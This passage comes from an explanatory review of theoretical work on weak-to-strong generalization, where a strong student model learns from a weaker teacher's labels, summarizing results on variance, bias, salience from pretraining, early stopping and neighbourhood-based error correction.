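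The teacher's error is fixed for a given input, but it acts like random noise because the student's features carry no information about it. In an example from Dong and colleagues, the teacher identifies a car's brand from its design, and the student identifies it from the logo. Noise in the teacher's training labels makes it misjudge certain designs. Cars with the same logo vary in design, so the teacher's mistakes about them tend to cancel out. They would not cancel for a brand that sells only one design, because the logo would then predict the mistake.

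The table applies the formulas to different amounts of overlap. It shows the student's variance as a percentage of the teacher's.

| Directions: student / teacher / shared | N = 2,000 | N = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 / 200 / 10 | 10% | 5% |
| 100 / 200 / 90 | 48% | 45% |
| 200 / 200 / 200 | 100% | 100% |

If the student's features overlap little with the teacher's, a student with enough data removes nearly all of the teacher's variance. If the two models use the same features, adding more labels doesn't help.

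Simulations by Dong and colleagues matched the formulas. With 10 shared directions, the student beat both its teacher and a strong model trained directly on the teacher's n noisy labels, provided that n was moderate and N was large. With 90 shared directions, it beat only the teacher. However, the task they describe is unusual because the true pattern has a variance of about 0.0003, far below the label noise of 0.01, so a student could do well mainly by suppressing noise.

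They also trained linear models to estimate people's ages from 20,000 photographs of faces. The student used CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, and the five teachers used networks pretrained as image classifiers. Adding random noise to the ages in the training data raised the PGR, as the theory predicts.

The PGR was also higher for teachers with less estimated overlap, but this is weak evidence about shared features. To compare representations of different lengths, Dong and colleagues first applied a random rotation to one of them. This destroys any real correspondence between the directions, so the expected overlap depends only on the number of directions and the lengths of the representations. Goel and colleagues provide better evidence. They found that students gain more from teachers whose answers differ from their own, though the link was modest after they adjusted for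 accuracy.

### When the student inherits the error

The formulas from Dong and colleagues cover variance, the part of the teacher's error that would change if it had trained on different noisy labels. The teacher also has bias, the error that remains on average because its features cannot fully represent the task. The paper gives only an upper bound on the student's bias, so it does not show how much of the teacher's bias a student can correct. In one simulation where label noise no longer dominated, the student could fail to beat its teacher.

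Bias is the more important problem for AI oversight. Human supervisors may misjudge a model's work because they cannot understand it, and retraining them on cleaner examples would not fix that.

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, proved that ordinary fine-tuning cannot remove such a bias completely. In their model, the strong model's usual behaviour is a mixture of several patterns, such as different personas, and the task is to adopt one of them. The teacher has the right pattern in a distorted form. Fine-tuning fits the teacher's labels while keeping the student close to its original behaviour, with a strength r. The student's expected squared error is then at least

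[b_w² + r² b_s² + r(1 − α)(1 − c)] / (1 + r)²

where b_w² is the squared bias of the teacher, b_s² is that of the original strong model, α is the share of the right pattern in the original mixture, and c measures how closely the teacher's pattern matches the right one. If r = 0, the student copies the teacher and its bias. If r is very large, it keeps its original behaviour.

Intermediate values of r can do better than either. If both squared biases are 0.4 and r = 1, the first two terms give 0.2, and the third term adds to this. So the bound allows a student to improve on its teacher, but some bias remains however many labels the teacher supplies.

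Somerstep and colleagues propose replacing the labels before training. They put some of the teacher's answers in the strong model's prompt as examples, have the strong model answer the remaining questions, and then fine-tune it on these new answers. In one test, the small model Falcon 7B had to answer questions in the style of a pirate. It got the style right but said John Wayne played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, given other pirate answers as examples, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

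In the theory, relabelling moves the teacher's answers towards the nearest mixture of patterns that the strong model already has. This removes errors that no such mixture can express, much as P_s does in the formula from Xue and colleagues. The guarantee assumes that the strong model already has the right pattern and that the distorted examples resemble it more than any other. The method could therefore fail if the teacher's mistakes made the examples look more like a different pattern.

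### Pretraining as a head start

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, come close to a direct proof of the salience claim for linear models. They suppose that pretraining has made one direction prominent in the student, so the ridge penalty restrains it less along that direction than along others. If r is now the correlation between this direction and the true rule, then with large amounts of data

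student's error − teacher's error = Δ − r²D

Δ is what the difference would be without pretraining, and D is never negative. If the teacher uses the best possible ridge penalty, Δ is at least zero, so the student can outperform the teacher only if r is large enough. In simulations with such a teacher, students outperformed it at some penalties when r was larger, but at none when r was small.

This result assumes that salience is set before training and that the student's features never change. In experiments, though, fine-tuning the whole model worked better than training a linear layer. Moniri and Hassani therefore also study small networks that learn features, on a task with an easy and a hard component. Their example is conversation in an unfamiliar language. Vocabulary and grammar are easy to learn but specific to the task, while logical reasoning is hard to learn but useful for many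 tasks.

The teacher starts from random weights and learns only the easy component. Pretraining has already aligned the student's weights with the hard component. After one step of gradient descent on the teacher's labels, the student's weights also align with the easy component and remain aligned with the hard one.

Here the student learns something new from the labels, so the result does not fit the idea that weak labels only bring out existing knowledge. The student's advantage comes from knowledge that the labels do not contain and that a short training run leaves intact. The theorem covers a single step and shows only that the weights align with both directions. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard component.

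### Finding a direction in a known subspace

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* analyses many training steps and assumes less prior knowledge. The target concept is one direction in a space of d dimensions. Pretraining has identified a subspace of s dimensions that contains this direction, but not the direction itself. For example, it might have identified which of the student's features concern politeness, but not which combination of them the task rewards.

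The student generates inputs that lie almost entirely in this subspace, and the teacher scores them. The student then trains on one input at a time, using a fixed nonlinear transformation of the scores. According to the main theorem, a constant fraction of the neurons assigned to the task align with the target direction after roughly s^1.5 steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. This figure does not depend on d, the total number of dimensions.

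The paper's simulation used 1,024 dimensions and a 128-dimensional subspace. A random direction in such a subspace typically has an alignment of about 0.09 with the target, where 1 is perfect. After 10,000 steps, the neurons that met the theorem's starting conditions reached an alignment of about 0.95. The neurons for a second, related task kept their own direction almost perfectly.

This helps reconcile the two interpretations of the salience claim from the probing experiments. The student needs rough knowledge of the concept beforehand, and training on weak labels then makes the exact concept easy to pick out. First training a student on unlabelled text from the task also helps, and the paper offers a similar explanation, that this training could concentrate the student's inputs in the right subspace.

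However, the theorem does not show that the student outperforms its teacher on the target task. It assumes that the teacher is closely aligned with the target direction, and the student's guaranteed alignment is limited by the teacher's errors. The student surpasses the teacher only by keeping features for other tasks. The proof also covers only the student's first layer, so it does not show that the final outputs for those tasks remain accurate.

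The paper also compares this procedure with ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, which was much slower and pulled the second task's neurons towards the target. But the inputs for ordinary fine-tuning covered all 1,024 dimensions, so much of the difference comes from the choice of inputs. Correct labels on the focused inputs used in this procedure might have worked at least as well.

### Students that win without pretraining

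Several results show that a student can beat its teacher even if pretraining has not made the concept salient. In the simplest case, from Moniri and Hassani, the student and teacher have identical features. The teacher learns from noisy labels by ridge regression, and its best penalty is the noise variance times the number of dimensions divided by the number of labels. With 500 dimensions, 2,000 labels and a noise variance of 1, the best penalty is 0.25.

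A teacher with a penalty below 0.25 fits too much noise, so a student with more training inputs than dimensions can outperform it by adding a small penalty of its own. If the teacher's penalty is 0.25 or more, no student of this kind can outperform it. A positive PGR therefore does not prove that the student has information its teacher lacks, because the student may only be reducing the noise that a badly tuned teacher fitted.

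Medvedev and colleagues (2025) studied teacher and student networks whose first layers keep their random starting weights, so neither network learns features. As Moniri and Hassani describe the result, a student much wider than its teacher can still outperform it, but only if its training stops early. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, attribute the need to stop early to the assumption of unlimited training data, under which a student trained to the end copies its teacher.

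Linear models learn strong directions first, so a student that stops training early can learn the correct pattern before it learns teacher errors that lie along weaker directions. In a random network, the strong directions come from the architecture, which makes some functions easier to learn than others.

The result by Medvedev and colleagues counts against the claim that a student needs pretrained knowledge of the task. It is compatible with the broader idea that a student succeeds when it can learn the correct pattern more easily than the teacher's errors.

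Oh and colleagues also start their student from random weights, but it learns its own features. Each input contains two signals and a patch of noise. Some signals are easy, and others are hard because they appear with either a positive or a negative sign, so a linear teacher cannot classify them. In their simulation, 40% of inputs had only easy signals, 30% had one of each, and 30% had only hard ones. The teacher could classify the first two groups but could do no better than chance on the third, so its best possible accuracy was about 85%, and it reached 85.1%.

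The student learns the hard signals from the mixed inputs, which the teacher labels correctly because of the easy signal. If we count each appearance of a hard signal, about two thirds come with a correct label. The correct label thus keeps its majority, as it does under random noise. How the student uses that majority depends on the number of training inputs:

- **75 inputs.** The student fitted every label, but its test accuracy stayed close to the teacher's.
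- **2,000 inputs.** It again fitted every label, including the wrong ones, but did better than the teacher on new inputs.
- **20,000 inputs.** It came close to perfect test accuracy early in training and then got worse.

For the third case, Oh and colleagues proved that at some point early in training, the student predicts the true label of every training input, including those the teacher got wrong. They observed the later decline but did not prove that it must happen. They suggest that the wrong labels begin to dominate the updates once the student has fitted the correct ones, as in ordinary training on noisy labels.

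A test on handwritten digits gave a similar but less certain pattern. The researchers darkened some digits to make them hard to classify and surrounded each digit with noise. They then trained a network, without stopping early, to tell pairs of even digits from pairs of odd ones.

| Training inputs for the student | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 86.1 | 84.6 |
| 1,000 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
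| 1,500 | 86.4 | 88.5 |
| 2,000 | 86.7 | 87.4 |
| 2,500 | 85.9 | 86.6 |

The student's lead grew and then shrank, as the theory suggests. But the decline after 1,000 inputs could be due to chance, because the student's accuracy had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points over only five runs.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) give another explanation, based on neighbourhoods in the data. Suppose a teacher labels ten close paraphrases of a review and gets two wrong. A student that gives all ten the same answer fits the teacher's labels best by choosing the correct one, which corrects the two errors. This works only if the student treats similar inputs alike and the teacher's errors are surrounded by correct labels, so if the teacher gets all ten wrong, the student will too.

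Xue and colleagues object that, in this theory, all correction comes from the student's failure to fit wrong labels. In their own example, the student fits every label and still corrects its teacher on new inputs. The two theories therefore describe different ways of correcting errors, and both could occur in a real student.

EleutherAI got poor results when it averaged the teacher's labels over similar texts, which is evidence against the neighbourhood explanation, at least for frozen activations. Fine-tuning may have created better neighbourhoods by changing the representation, but the test did not measure this.
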